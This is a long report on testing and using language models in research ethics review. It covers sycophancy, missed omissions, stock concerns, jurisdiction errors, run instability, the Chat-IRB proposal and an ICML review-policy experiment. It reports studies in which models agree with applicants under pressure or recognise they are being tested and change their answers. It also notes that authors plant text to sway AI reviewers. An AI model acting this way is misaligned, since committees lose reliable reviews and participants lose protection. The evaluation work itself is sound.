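The test should phrase applicants' assertions in several ways. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. Many newer models agreed less often with a statement ending in "right?" than with one version of the neutral question. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking, 105 of the 106 models agreed more often than they did with the neutral question, by an average of 24 percentage points. A model could therefore pass a test that uses only one phrasing and still agree with an applicant who writes, "We have decided on a single signature. Is that acceptable?"

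Some rebuttals should contain a plausible but wrong argument, such as the claim that a signature given at the start remains sufficient because dementia progresses slowly. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that incorrect justifications written by another model disrupted performance more than the other kinds of misleading suggestion. The rebuttals should also look like ordinary correspondence, since Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognized that they were being tested and chose their answers accordingly.

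### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to be sycophantic, but this works poorly. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), such an instruction had little effect on most models and made some worse. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus improved the most but remained somewhat sycophantic.

Giving the model a neutral role has somewhat better support. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites an earlier finding that opinions stated in the first person produce more sycophancy than opinions attributed to someone else. A committee's office could therefore present the protocol to the model as another person's work and the applicant's reply as a document to assess. Removing names would address bias toward prestigious applicants, provided the office kept the details of staff and equipment that affect safety.

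In an independent first review, the model completes its list of issues before it sees any reply. This keeps the reply from influencing the list but may do little to protect the final verdict. Huang and Zhang compared models that had only a verdict in the conversation with models that also had their own written reasons. The reasons reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by 3.1 percentage points on average, and by 6.3 points in the five models that moved most. Filler text that claimed careful thought but gave no argument provided much of the same protection, so the reasons themselves probably contributed little. The committee should therefore store the first list outside the conversation and have a person decide when a concern is resolved.

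Requiring the model to quote the new safeguard from the revised protocol before it drops a flag could help with that decision, because an empty assertion would give it nothing suitable to quote. Wang and colleagues list mandatory citations and scores tied to explicit evidence among the ways to make AI reviewers more reliable, but they did not test whether these measures reduce caving. Quotations can also mislead. GPT-4.1 cited genuine text from consent forms to support permissions that the forms did not give, so a person would need to check that the quoted passage actually solves the problem. Some authors have planted text in their submissions to sway AI reviewers, and an office would have to screen for this separately.

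Developers can also train models to resist sycophancy. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes two models that, after fine-tuning, correctly rejected 99 to 100 percent of requests for medical misinformation. Both still performed well on ten tests of general and biomedical knowledge, which the researchers took as a sign that the models had not begun to reject reasonable requests. Knowledge tests are a weak check for ethics review, because a model could pass a medical exam and still object to every placebo arm. A committee would want to see how many sound protocols such a model flags before using it.

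## Missed omissions, false alarms and unstable reviews

A model whose judgment never changes under pressure from applicants can still overlook the missing capacity plan in the dementia trial. It can also report safeguards as missing when the protocol already contains them, cite another country's law, or list different issues when the office repeats the review.

### Noticing what is missing

A reviewer can discover that the dementia trial's consent form omits the lumbar puncture by comparing it with the protocol, but this comparison won't reveal the missing plan for participants who lose capacity, because neither document mentions one.

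Language models have had trouble finding omissions even when they can compare a document with the original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of it removed, then asked what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71 percent, and GPT-4o had 42 percent. Three of the models also looked for stray lines the researchers had inserted into poems and code, and each had an F1 of at least 86 percent.

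The likely reason is that a model's attention mechanism relates the tokens in a text to one another, and a deleted line leaves no tokens to relate. When Fu and colleagues put a marker at each gap, scores rose by 35.7 percent on average. A committee can't do this, because anyone able to place the marker would already know what was missing. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they could overlook one serious gap in a nearly complete protocol.

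Those models date from 2025 or earlier. A current model that can run code could probably solve the whole benchmark with a file-comparison program, but such a program can't detect when researchers never wrote a plan that their protocol needs.

A test on medical notes comes closer to ethics review. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied notes like those AI "scribes" draft from doctor-patient conversations. They removed one fact from some notes, added or altered one in others, and had a GPT model score each note against the transcript. Across eight versions of the prompt and scoring method, the model scored notes with an added or altered fact below the correct version 79 to 94 percent of the time, counting ties as half. For notes with a missing fact, the range was 50 to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

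Asking the model whether anything important was missing mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they were complete. With yes-or-no answers, it flagged 40 percent of the notes with omissions, up from 10 percent, and 32 percent of the complete notes, up from 9 percent. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one worked better. The table applies the measured rates to 100 notes, assuming 20 have an omission.

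| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged | Correct flags per 100 notes | False alarms per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether anything is missing | 40.3% | 31.8% | 8 | 25 |
| List facts, then check each, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 5 | 2 |
| List and check in one prompt, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 7 | 5 |

Listing the facts removed most of the false alarms, but even the best method missed more than 60 percent of the flawed notes. People miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions. They caught about the same share of the factual errors, so omissions did not seem harder to catch.

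The GPT model in the first row could not reason before it answered, so its results may understate what current models can do. A Gemini model that did reason caught about 20 percent of omissions with one of the ordinary prompts, at a false-alarm rate below 4 percent. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) had models score medical chatbot answers that clinicians had judged complete or incomplete. On one of its two datasets, the probability that a complete answer outscored an incomplete one was between 0.49 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

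The checklist for an ethics review has to come from the regulations and from thought about the particular study, not from a transcript, and a model will never check an item that is not on the list. For every long study of a progressive disease, a committee could add a standing question about what happens to participants who can no longer consent. That would catch the gap in the dementia trial, but not a gap that nobody had anticipated.

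It also matters how serious the missed items are. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test in which models' clinical answers covered administrative points well but often left out urgent ones, such as when to seek emergency care. It recommends capping the score of any answer with a safety-critical omission. With this cap, a review that missed the capacity plan would fail no matter how many smaller points it raised. If items were weighted by severity instead, the smaller points would make up part of the loss.

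Testing this by deleting passages from protocols will be harder than it sounds. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and 55 failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Remaining mentions also caused both of their list-based methods to fail. A protocol with liver tests in its budget but not in its schedule would present the same difficulty.

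### Stock concerns and sound protocols

All ten model reports on the "Sephora Kids" proposal raised between six and nine issues, and eight was the most common number for both models. Hey and colleagues attribute this consistency to the usual length of model output more than to the proposal. Their prompt probably contributed, because its limit of 500 to 1,000 words leaves room for five to ten issues at about 100 words each. The prompt also included an instruction to point out any key ethical area that the proposal did not address.

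Some of the concerns seem generic. Seven of the ten reports raised data security, even though the proposal promised to store all data securely. A few of these may have been reasonable requests for more detail. But writing about research ethics mentions consent, privacy and security so often that a model is likely to raise them for almost any study.

Raters could detect stock concerns with a matching test. They would read one concern from a model's report alongside the protocol it was written about and an unrelated one, then say which protocol it belongs to. They could match "The clinic's own doctors should not seek consent" to a dementia trial, but they would have to guess with "The researchers should protect participants' data" because it applies to almost any study.

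To measure whether a model objects too much, a test must include protocols that need no changes. Hey and colleagues point out that an excellent review may raise no issues, and Fukataki and colleagues report that comments from some Japanese boards are as short as "no issues". The instructions should therefore offer "no changes needed" as an answer, and researchers should report how often the model gives it for sound protocols.

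The final versions of real applications, with every requested change made, are a natural source of sound protocols. But approved protocols can still have faults, as other reference standards can. Fox and colleagues checked 98 doctor-written notes that other researchers use as a standard, and every one differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 7 to 11 discrepancies. A panel should read the approved protocols again and record any remaining faults, so that a model isn't marked down for finding them.

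Checklists can also produce false alarms. One simple system in Fox and colleagues' study checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7 percent of complete notes, because no real note contains everything a patient says. An ethics checklist that asked every study for a safety board, an insurance policy and a plan for incidental findings would likewise flag a harmless survey.

Reviewers of software face a similar burden. *ABSENTIA* (2026) describes a system that searches web applications for places where the software fails to check that a user has permission. The system reports about 77 findings per application, and its verification step confirms roughly half. It gives most findings its highest confidence rating, so a person has to read them all in no particular order. An ethics office with two staff could not keep using a reviewer that produced so many findings without a useful ranking.

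### Rules from the wrong country or year

A model may cite a rule that does not exist, or a real one that does not apply. Regulations from different countries use similar words for different duties, and old versions remain online after new ones replace them. For example, a model trained on both versions of the Common Rule could easily cite as current law the old list of vulnerable groups, which included pregnant women.

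Direct counts of such errors in ethics review are scarce, but results on exam-style questions suggest that models are weaker on regulations. Every model that Ding and colleagues tested scored lower on interpreting regulations than on general research ethics, by 1 to 11 percentage points. Reasoning before answering raised the regulatory scores of three ordinary Qwen models by 2 to 3 points, while their general scores stayed level or fell. Working through a rule's conditions may therefore help a little, though the two sets of questions may also have differed in difficulty. Ding and colleagues' review system, Mirror, periodically searches for new policies and adds them to its rule base, which should reduce errors from outdated law if the old rules are also removed.

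Privacy law shows how much a country's rules can matter. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* (Fareed, Fatima and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the US health privacy law, HIPAA, with the European Union's GDPR. HIPAA relies mainly on institutions to control patient data, while the GDPR requires consent or another lawful basis and gives individuals rights such as access and erasure. If the dementia trial took place in Dublin, a model that asked for a HIPAA form would waste the researchers' time, and one that ignored the GDPR would miss a legal duty.

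Cultural assumptions are harder to check than citations. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* argues that models reproduce the imbalances of language and culture in their training text, and Hey and colleagues mention earlier evidence of cultural bias in models' moral judgments. Neither work measures the effect on protocol review. A model could plausibly treat a signed form as the only proper consent. But the Common Rule lets a committee waive signatures for minimal-risk research in communities where signing forms is not the norm, if researchers document consent another way. A model trained mainly on one region's language may fit local practice better, but Fareed and colleagues warn that it can also carry local biases.

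To separate these errors, researchers could vary the language of an application and the country of the study independently.

| | Study in the United States | Study in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Application in English | US rules | Japanese rules |
| Application in Japanese | US rules | Japanese rules |

The model's legal objections should change with the country (columns) but not with the language (rows). If they changed when only the language changed, the model would be guessing the country from the language. To catch invented rules, the office could require a section number with every citation. Software can check whether the section exists, and a person can then check whether it is in force and applies to the study.

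### Different runs, prompts and versions

A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, so two reviews of the same protocol can diverge after a few words. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. The results in *ABSENTIA* varied between runs even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always choose the most probable token. However, whether the system found a flaw depended more on the application than on the run.

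Researchers should measure the stability of reviews by comparing the issues they list, because reviews with similar wording can list different issues. Pairs of GPT-4o's five "Sephora Kids" reports scored between 0.75 and 0.80 on a standard measure of text similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, but only three of the five mentioned harm to the community.

Stable answers can also be wrong. Fox and colleagues' eight ordinary designs gave the same verdict on the same note 93 percent of the time, but barely distinguished notes with omissions from complete ones. Repetition averages out random errors, but not errors the model makes every time. Asking the model eight times and combining its scores raised the best design's result only from 0.585 to 0.634.

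Models' ratings of seriousness were much less stable. Two models that graded the importance of the same medical details without written criteria had a kappa of 0.18, while a different pair using written criteria reached 0.66. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the criteria because the items also differed, but a committee that wants a model to rank its concerns should still define "serious" first.

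Settings that an office never sees can matter as much as the prompt. Fox and colleagues tested the same prompt with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the model flagged 23 percent of notes with omissions and 22 percent of complete notes, so its flags were almost uninformative. With reasoning and a recalibrated threshold, the figures were 37 and 6 percent. A hospital that turned off reasoning to save money could lose most of the benefit without any obvious change in the reports.

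A company may also update a model without changing its name. Fukataki and colleagues used the ChatGPT website and noted the model by hand, since they had no automatic record of versions, prompts and times. They plan to log these in future. An ethics office should log them too, and rerun a fixed set of applications after every change. It should look at individual results, because a new version might find 40 of 50 planted flaws, as many as the old one, but miss six that the old one caught.

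### Lost text and shortened names

Before a model can review an application, software has to turn the files into text. Fukataki and colleagues found that ChatGPT handled PDFs poorly when they had complex layouts or stored text as images. Converting the files to Word and standardizing the headings made the output noticeably more stable. If text extraction drops a page, the model may report that a safeguard described there is missing, or overlook a risk described on the same page.

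Newer models handle images better, as ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking did in Besançon and Isenberg's check of conference papers. An office can test whether format matters for its own files by submitting the same application as clean text, a PDF and a scan, then comparing the issues listed in the three reviews.

Small changes to terms can also change their meaning. The Japanese protocol in Fukataki and colleagues' test concerned "trastuzumab BS", and some outputs shortened the name to "trastuzumab". In Japanese drug names, "BS" marks a biosimilar, which is another manufacturer's close copy of a biological drug. A reviewer who thought the trial used the original product might look up the wrong safety data. Software could compare every drug name, dose and number in a model's summary with the source and highlight any that don't match exactly.

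### Public cases and confidential applications

Tests for these errors need applications that the model has not seen before, but researchers often use public ones. *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing*, a study of publication ethics rather than research protocols, tested Gemini and DeepSeek on public cases from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on disputes and misconduct. If a case and its published discussion were in the training data, a model could repeat the experts' answer without working it out. Fukataki and colleagues' fictional trial was also public, but their results are less vulnerable to this problem because the models only had to extract information from a document they were given.

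Changing a decisive fact in a public case is a good check for memorized answers. Suppose a well-known case is unacceptable because patients on placebo go without an effective drug, and researchers alter it so that no effective drug exists. A model that still raised the original objection would probably be recalling the case or reacting to the word "placebo", and either would be a reason to distrust its score. Researchers can also compare results on public cases with results on equally difficult cases written after the model's training ended.

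Real applications would make better tests, but they contain trade secrets, unpublished ideas and sometimes personal information. Fukataki and colleagues consider it inappropriate to put such documents into cloud services like ChatGPT. Ding and colleagues had to use invented applications for their simulated committee because no records of real deliberations were public. Hey and colleagues published all twelve reviews of the "Sephora Kids" proposal but withheld the proposal to protect intellectual property, so nobody else can check whether the seven complaints about data security were justified.

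Document length used to be another obstacle. Mori and colleagues wrote study descriptions of no more than 100 words, in English, partly because the ChatGPT of early 2023 could process only about 2,000 words. Current models can read a complete application, so access to the documents is now the greater problem.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues have proposed a national database of anonymized committee decisions. It would give researchers far more material, including a baseline for judging whether a committee or a model is too strict. But anonymizing an application can remove details that matter for its ethics, such as a disease so rare that naming it could identify the patients. Developers could also train models on the published decisions, which would then no longer be a clean test.

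Hospitals could avoid both problems by running the test themselves. Researchers would send them the prompts, the scoring rules and a model that can run on hospital computers, and the hospitals would return only the counts of missed issues and false alarms. Outsiders would have to trust each hospital's scoring, so a second reviewer there should independently score a sample of the applications.

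## Committees working with a model's review

A model that misses a third of serious flaws could still improve a committee's review if it catches some that members tend to overlook. But members might trust a much better model so much that they stop reading applications closely, which could make the review worse. Most proposals leave the decision with people, so the most useful test would compare committees that use a model with committees working alone. None of the tests described so far made that comparison.

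### The Chat-IRB proposal

In their essay *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose giving each committee its own model. The institution would gather the committee's past applications, decision letters, minutes and policies, along with relevant laws and literature. It would then choose a base model, perhaps a small open one that runs on its own servers. Developers would fine-tune the model first on research ethics in general and then on the committee's records, and enable it to look up past decisions and current rules. Before the committee used the model, staff and lawyers would check its output, partly by comparing it with past decisions on similar cases.

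The finished model would have four uses. The last column shows how each might apply to the dementia trial.

| Use | What the model would do | In the dementia trial |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Flag missing information and recommend exemption, expedited review or full review | Report the missing injury statement and recommend full review |
| Preliminary review | Summarize the study, find similar cases and tentatively assess risk and benefit | Find earlier trials of drugs that affected the liver |
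| Consistency checking | Compare a proposed decision with past ones, and the study's documents with one another | Find an earlier dementia study in which the committee required repeated capacity checks |
| Decision support | Answer members' questions during deliberation | Find guidance on stopping a patient's current medicine |

Screening sounds like the most routine of these uses, but it includes recommending whether the full committee will discuss the application at all.

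Once the model was in use, auditors would regularly compare its recommendations with the committee's final decisions, and developers would use the differences to retrain it. But members would often have seen the model's output before deciding. If they deferred to it, the differences would shrink and the model would appear to be improving. To detect this, the committee would have to keep reviewing some applications without the model.

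### Delay, inconsistency and too few reviewers

*Rewriting the ethical review rule book using artificial intelligence* (Kombe, 2025) describes a tool meant to prevent long delays in ethics review. Francis Kombe, who heads the South African organization EthiXPERT, once waited nine months for approval of a master's project and received a single comment. The tool condenses applications, some longer than 1,000 pages, into 20-page summaries, identifies key issues and suggests a decision, which reviewers can accept, change or reject. Kombe's team built it into RHInnO Ethics, an online review platform that more than 30 committees in ten African countries already used.

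According to Kombe, approval of a complex protocol could take three years before the platform existed and six months to a year with the platform alone. Kombe estimates that the AI tool could reduce this to one to four weeks. That figure is a developer's forecast, and most of the reduction from three years came from the platform without AI. A reviewer who read only the 20 pages would miss the second lumbar puncture if the model had left it out.

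Staff shortages are a problem in richer countries too. Some American ethics offices have only one employee, according to Joel Seah, who co-wrote *Chat-IRB?* and is cited in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025). Delays can push researchers to rush a study when their grant has a deadline. In an interview about the proposal by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, Seah adds that some delays come from real disagreements over which safeguards a study needs, and that a model may not resolve these disagreements. Seah also argues that a delay is justified if the model causes it by finding valid concerns that the committee used to miss. This argument would not justify delays caused by false alarms.

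The argument that a model would make review more consistent is strongest within a single committee. Porsdam Mann and colleagues complain that committees often have no searchable record of their decisions, so members may treat similar studies differently without knowing it. A model with access to past decisions could reveal these inconsistencies. It would do less to reduce differences between committees, because each model would learn its own committee's habits. Porsdam Mann and colleagues concede this for social and behavioral research, where risks such as damage to someone's reputation are hard to quantify.

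### Over-reliance, old biases and loss of skill

Zhao reports in *Science* that critics fear committees will rely too heavily on models, models will perpetuate biases, and commercial review boards will put efficiency ahead of thoroughness. Porsdam Mann and colleagues share the first two concerns. To reduce over-reliance, they recommend training members to question the model's output, attaching reminders that it can be wrong, and setting rules for when human judgment takes precedence. They offer no evidence that these measures work, and members could easily learn to ignore a reminder that appears on every report.

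On bias, Seah replies that people struggle to detect and correct their own biases, whereas developers can audit and retrain a model. Researchers can test a model on hundreds of pairs of applications that differ in one detail, which no committee would have time to review. Seah also wants committees to label past decisions they now consider biased, and to feel free to depart from mistaken ones. But someone must first recognize those decisions, and the members who made them may find that difficult.

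The risk that committee members will lose skill is harder to answer. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that members may think less deeply about a study if they believe a model has already done most of the review, and that their ethical skills could decline over time. Seah (2025), in *Should RECs Defer to GenAI in Rendering Ethical Judgements?*, responds that many committees have little ethical expertise to begin with, since their members are often scientists, lawyers, religious leaders and lay people, with few or no ethicists. Seah argues that such committees should use a well-built model as a stopgap until they recruit ethicists.

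Committee members who lack expertise in ethics are also less able to recognize a bad answer from a model. Seah makes this point to Kusterbeck, contrasting committee members with doctors, whose training helps them question a diagnostic tool. The argument for using a model as a stopgap therefore depends on how often it makes mistakes that non-ethicists fail to notice, which a trial could measure. The stopgap might also last for years, because an institution that already has a model may feel less pressure to hire an ethicist. Whether a committee may hand over moral judgment at all is a separate question.

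The World Health Organization (WHO) considers over-reliance a particular risk in poorer countries where reviewers have had little training, according to *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026). *Chat-IRB for LMICs* (2026), a reply to critics with Seah as first author, accepts that these countries would find it harder to build a suitable model, but argues that a model could provide constant training and a minimum standard of review where reviewers are scarce. A national model could also help stop "ethics dumping", in which researchers move a study to a country with weaker oversight. Overstretched volunteers may benefit most from a model's review, though they also have the least time to check it.

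Brian Earp, another author of *Chat-IRB?*, asks in Kusterbeck's article who is responsible if a model misses something important. Thomas Harter, who chairs a US hospital system's review board, describes a similar problem without AI, in which researchers assume the board will catch their errors while the board assumes the researchers have made sure the study is sound. A model would give both groups something else to rely on. Keeping the final vote with people makes clear who approved the study but does not ensure that any of them examined what the model missed. Seah leaves legal liability to lawyers and policymakers, and asks how often anyone has traced harm to a committee's decision.

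Seah expects for-profit boards to adopt these tools first, because they have the money to build them quickly. A board could use the time saved to discuss difficult studies or to process more applications. Reports of faster approval would not show which it had done, so the board would also need to publish how many serious flaws it found in test applications.

### The ICML 2026 experiment

The best evidence on how access to models changes human review comes from ICML, a large machine-learning conference. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared a conservative policy there, which banned language models, with a permissive one. The permissive policy let reviewers use models to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

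The researchers took 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted the permissive policy and randomly moved 1,686 of them to the conservative one. Scores and decisions hardly differed between the two groups.

| Outcome | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
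| Average review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

The senior reviewers who oversaw the process rated reviews under the permissive policy 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for review length halved that difference.

In a second comparison, the researchers randomly assigned one of the two policies to each of 1,920 reviewers who had agreed to either. They could compare reviews from both groups for 940 papers. Reviews under the permissive policy were 199 characters longer on average, but scores, confidence and rated quality did not measurably differ.

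Many reviewers broke the rules on using language models. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the conservative policy reported using a language model, and 36.5 percent of those under the permissive policy reported at least one prohibited use. AI-text detection software classed 48.2 percent of sampled reviews from the randomized conservative group as human-written, compared with 35.4 percent from the permissive group. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a policy, which may be much smaller than the effect of using a model.

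In the second comparison, the 95% interval for the policy's effect on scores ran from −0.07 to 0.07 points. Dividing these limits by the share of reviewers whose behavior the policy changed gives a rough limit for the effect on those reviewers. If that share was 13 in 100, as estimated with detection software, the effect could be as large as half a point in either direction. In the survey, 91.5 percent of reviewers under the permissive policy reported some use, 69 percentage points more than under the conservative one. If the policy changed the behavior of 69 in 100 reviewers, the limit would be about 0.1 points. The true limit could lie between these two figures, because the software checks for AI-written text while the survey counted any use.

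Reviewers at ICML were also not allowed to ask a model for its verdict. An earlier trial at the ICLR 2025 conference, which Kim, Deng and colleagues summarize, came closer to giving reviewers a second opinion. It covered more than 20,000 reviews and gave some reviewers automated feedback on what they had written. Of those reviewers, 27 percent revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who did not know which version they were reading found them more informative. James Zou, who worked on a trial of about that size, concludes in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that AI is good at spotting gaps but judgment calls still need people.

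In peer review, as in ethics review, busy people read long documents and often disagree. But ICML's reviewers are machine-learning specialists who probably know more about how models fail than a lay committee member does. They also write individual reviews, whereas a committee meets and votes, so one alert member can correct the others or a confident one can spread a model's mistake. The conference accepts about a quarter of papers, while most ethics applications are eventually approved after changes. An experiment on ethics review would therefore need to measure which changes reviewers request, and ICML's scores provide no equivalent.

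### A trial with ethics committees

The English exercises in which about twenty committees review the same application would be a good starting point. Researchers could randomly assign the committees to three groups. The first group would work without a model. Members of the second would receive the model's report with the application. Members of the third would write down their own concerns first and receive the report just before the meeting.

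Every committee would review the same ten applications, five of them sound and five with two serious flaws each. A panel of experts would agree on the flaws beforehand. The applications would be invented or already decided, so mistakes would not endanger anyone.

Suppose committees working alone find 60 percent of the serious flaws, and researchers want to detect an increase to 80 percent. Each group would need about 80 attempts to find a flaw, by a standard calculation. But one committee's ten attempts are not independent, and even a correlation of 0.1 between them nearly doubles the number of attempts needed. Each group would then need 16 committees, or 48 across the three groups. The trial is feasible if most of England's committees, which numbered 67 in 2017, agree to take part. Researchers should run a pilot first, because 60 percent may be optimistic. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a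 conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper.

The total number of flaws found would not be enough to detect over-reliance. Researchers should also count the flaws the model reported separately from those it missed. The invented results below assume that the model found seven of the ten flaws. Each group has 160 attempts.

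| Group | Found, of flaws in the model's report | Found, of flaws the model missed | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 67 of 112 | 29 of 48 | 96 of 160 |
| Report received with the application | 105 of 112 | 15 of 48 | 120 of 160 |
| Report received after members' own review | 100 of 112 | 27 of 48 | 127 of 160 |

Members who received the model's report with the application found more flaws overall than members without a model, but only about half as many of the flaws the model had missed. At those rates, the committees would do better without the model if an update or an unfamiliar type of study reduced the share of flaws it found to below 46 percent.

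Giving members the model's report later might protect their independence, but it would save them little reading time. An application can spend most of the time before a decision in a queue, so a model might save hours of work without speeding up approval. The trial should therefore record both the hours that staff and members spend and the days until a decision.

Experts would count needless changes by judging whether each request in a letter protects participants or corrects a real error, without knowing which group wrote the letter. An overall rating would be less reliable. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded with useless text.

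Committees in the group without a model might use one anyway, as ICML's reviewers did. Researchers could ask members about this in an anonymous survey, but they should still analyze each committee in its assigned group. Otherwise, differences between committees that follow the rules and those that don't could distort the comparison.

Loss of skill would take longer to study. After a year of regular use, researchers could remove the model and give all the committees new applications. If the committees that had used it found fewer flaws than those that had always worked alone, they would probably have lost some skill. A fourth group could work with an experienced ethicist instead of a model, which would test whether Seah's stopgap is nearly as useful as the ethicist it temporarily replaces.

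### What official bodies advise

WHO announced its July 2026 report in September. The report is mainly about reviewing research that uses or studies AI, but a short chapter covers committees' own use of AI. The possible benefits include faster reviews and fewer inconsistencies between committees. The risks include invented statements, disclosure of confidential applications and excessive deference to the model. WHO also doubts that one model could support every member's specialized role, and warns that researchers could learn to phrase applications so that a model doesn't flag them.

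WHO suggests that committee members help design a model for ethics review, which may be better than using a general commercial one. It advises committees to find out whether they could be legally liable for relying on a model that missed a serious concern, and it opposes replacing human deliberation with AI. However, the report's closing list of considerations for ethics committees does not cover their own use of AI. The chapter cites the 2024 seven-case study by Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, which is now old, for evidence on models' performance.

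In Kusterbeck's November 2025 article, Seah said that no guidance specifically addressed generative AI in ethics review. The US body that accredits research protection programs had held a webinar on the subject. Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, director of regulatory affairs at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research, told Kusterbeck that AI could help classify applications and check that they are complete, but was unreliable for full ethical review.

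It is unclear how many committees already use these models. Seah said in the same article that they were not yet using generative AI to support their reviews, while WHO thinks it likely that some committees or individual members are, but neither gives a count. Banning models doesn't ensure that a committee's members won't use them, since more than a fifth of the ICML reviewers surveyed under a ban said they had used one.

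## What the results say about moral judgment in AI

Suppose a model gives the same decision as an ethics committee on 95 of 100 new applications, including nine of the ten that the committee refused. None of the tests described so far compared decisions on real applications in this way, but if one did and a model scored that well, many people would conclude that the model had sound moral judgment. That conclusion depends on three further claims:

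1. The model reached its decisions by weighing the reasons for and against each study.
2. The committee's decisions were right.
3. The model would do as well on studies unlike those in the test.

A hospital that wanted the model to make decisions would need a fourth claim, that being right often enough gives a model the authority to decide.

### Rules, familiar concerns and reasons

A model can match a committee without weighing ethical considerations. Some matches come from access to the rules, since GPT-4.1 found far more violations in Mirror's test once it had the rules and the relevant passages. Others come from familiarity with typical concerns. Writing about dementia research mentions loss of capacity so often that a model could raise it for any trial with "dementia" in the title. The committee's letter on the dementia trial would mention capacity too, so the scorers would score that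 model the same as one that had worked out how 18 months of the disease would affect these participants.

Testers can't easily tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem, a term from a research plan that Julia Haas and colleagues published in *Nature*.

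Even perfect prediction of a committee's decisions would not show that a model has good moral judgment. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare moral judgment with mathematics in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to math questions would also predict their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at math. A model that perfectly predicted a committee would likewise repeat its errors, and the re-examination of approved US protocols in the 1990s suggests that committees do make them.

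In an interview about the proposal by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, Joel Seah compares ethics committees to judges but prefers the term "decision summary" to "precedent", because "precedent" might imply that past decisions are binding. Scoring a model against past decisions means treating them as binding, since a departure from them counts as an error.

The third claim, about unfamiliar studies, has some direct evidence against it, at least for models from 2024 and early 2025. In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 short moral cases from published datasets and collected answers from six models and members of the public. They kept only the best human answer for each case. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of five questions, and GPT-4o did better on four.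 The results imply that raters would choose GPT-4o's answer over the human one about 58 percent of the time when judging which better identified the morally important features of a case.

Those cases were public, so the models may have been trained on them, and whoever wrote them had already picked out the facts that mattered. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases that buried the important facts among irrelevant ones. Several models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered in these cases. A full application is much more like these than the earlier cases. In the protocol for the dementia trial, the five cases of liver damage would appear among pages on dosing, storage and statistics.

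### Authority to decide

A model could be right more often than a committee and still have no authority to approve a study, just as a law student who correctly predicted every ruling of a court could not issue one. The Common Rule's requirements on voting, conflicts of interest and written reasons for refusal probably improve decisions, but they also make particular people accountable for the result.

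Moral disagreement makes the question of authority harder. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a professional medical ethicist. The ethicist rated possible responses to each case on four duties and said which response was right, and the program worked out a rule that explained those verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated the advice of the one who trained it. A language model fine-tuned on one committee's records can learn from conflicting decisions, but someone still has to choose the committee. The paper treats the choice of whose judgments to use as a problem of political legitimacy as well as moral justification.

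Seah draws a related distinction between trusting a model and relying on it. On this view, trust is a relationship with someone who can be held responsible, so until AI can be held accountable as people can, a committee should ask only whether the model is reliable enough to use.

A model's accuracy would still matter morally. If a model regularly found dangerous studies that a committee had approved, a committee that refused to look at its reports would be failing participants, regardless of who had the legal authority to decide. A committee could therefore have a duty to consult a model that performed well enough, without the model gaining any authority to decide.

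### Agreement with physicians

Studies of medical ethics have compared models with people on a larger scale than studies of ethics review have. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), mostly at the Mayo Clinic, wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy for *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack refuses treatment, and the question is whether the ambulance crew should take him to the hospital. Five physicians from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology answered every case, and their majority answer served as the reference.

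The physicians agreed well with one another (kappa = 0.77). The models agreed with them poorly at first, but much better after the researchers revised the prompts.

| Model | Matches before | Kappa before | Matches after | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 27 of 44 | 0.32 | 39 of 44 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 of 44 | 0.14 | 40 of 44 | 0.82 |
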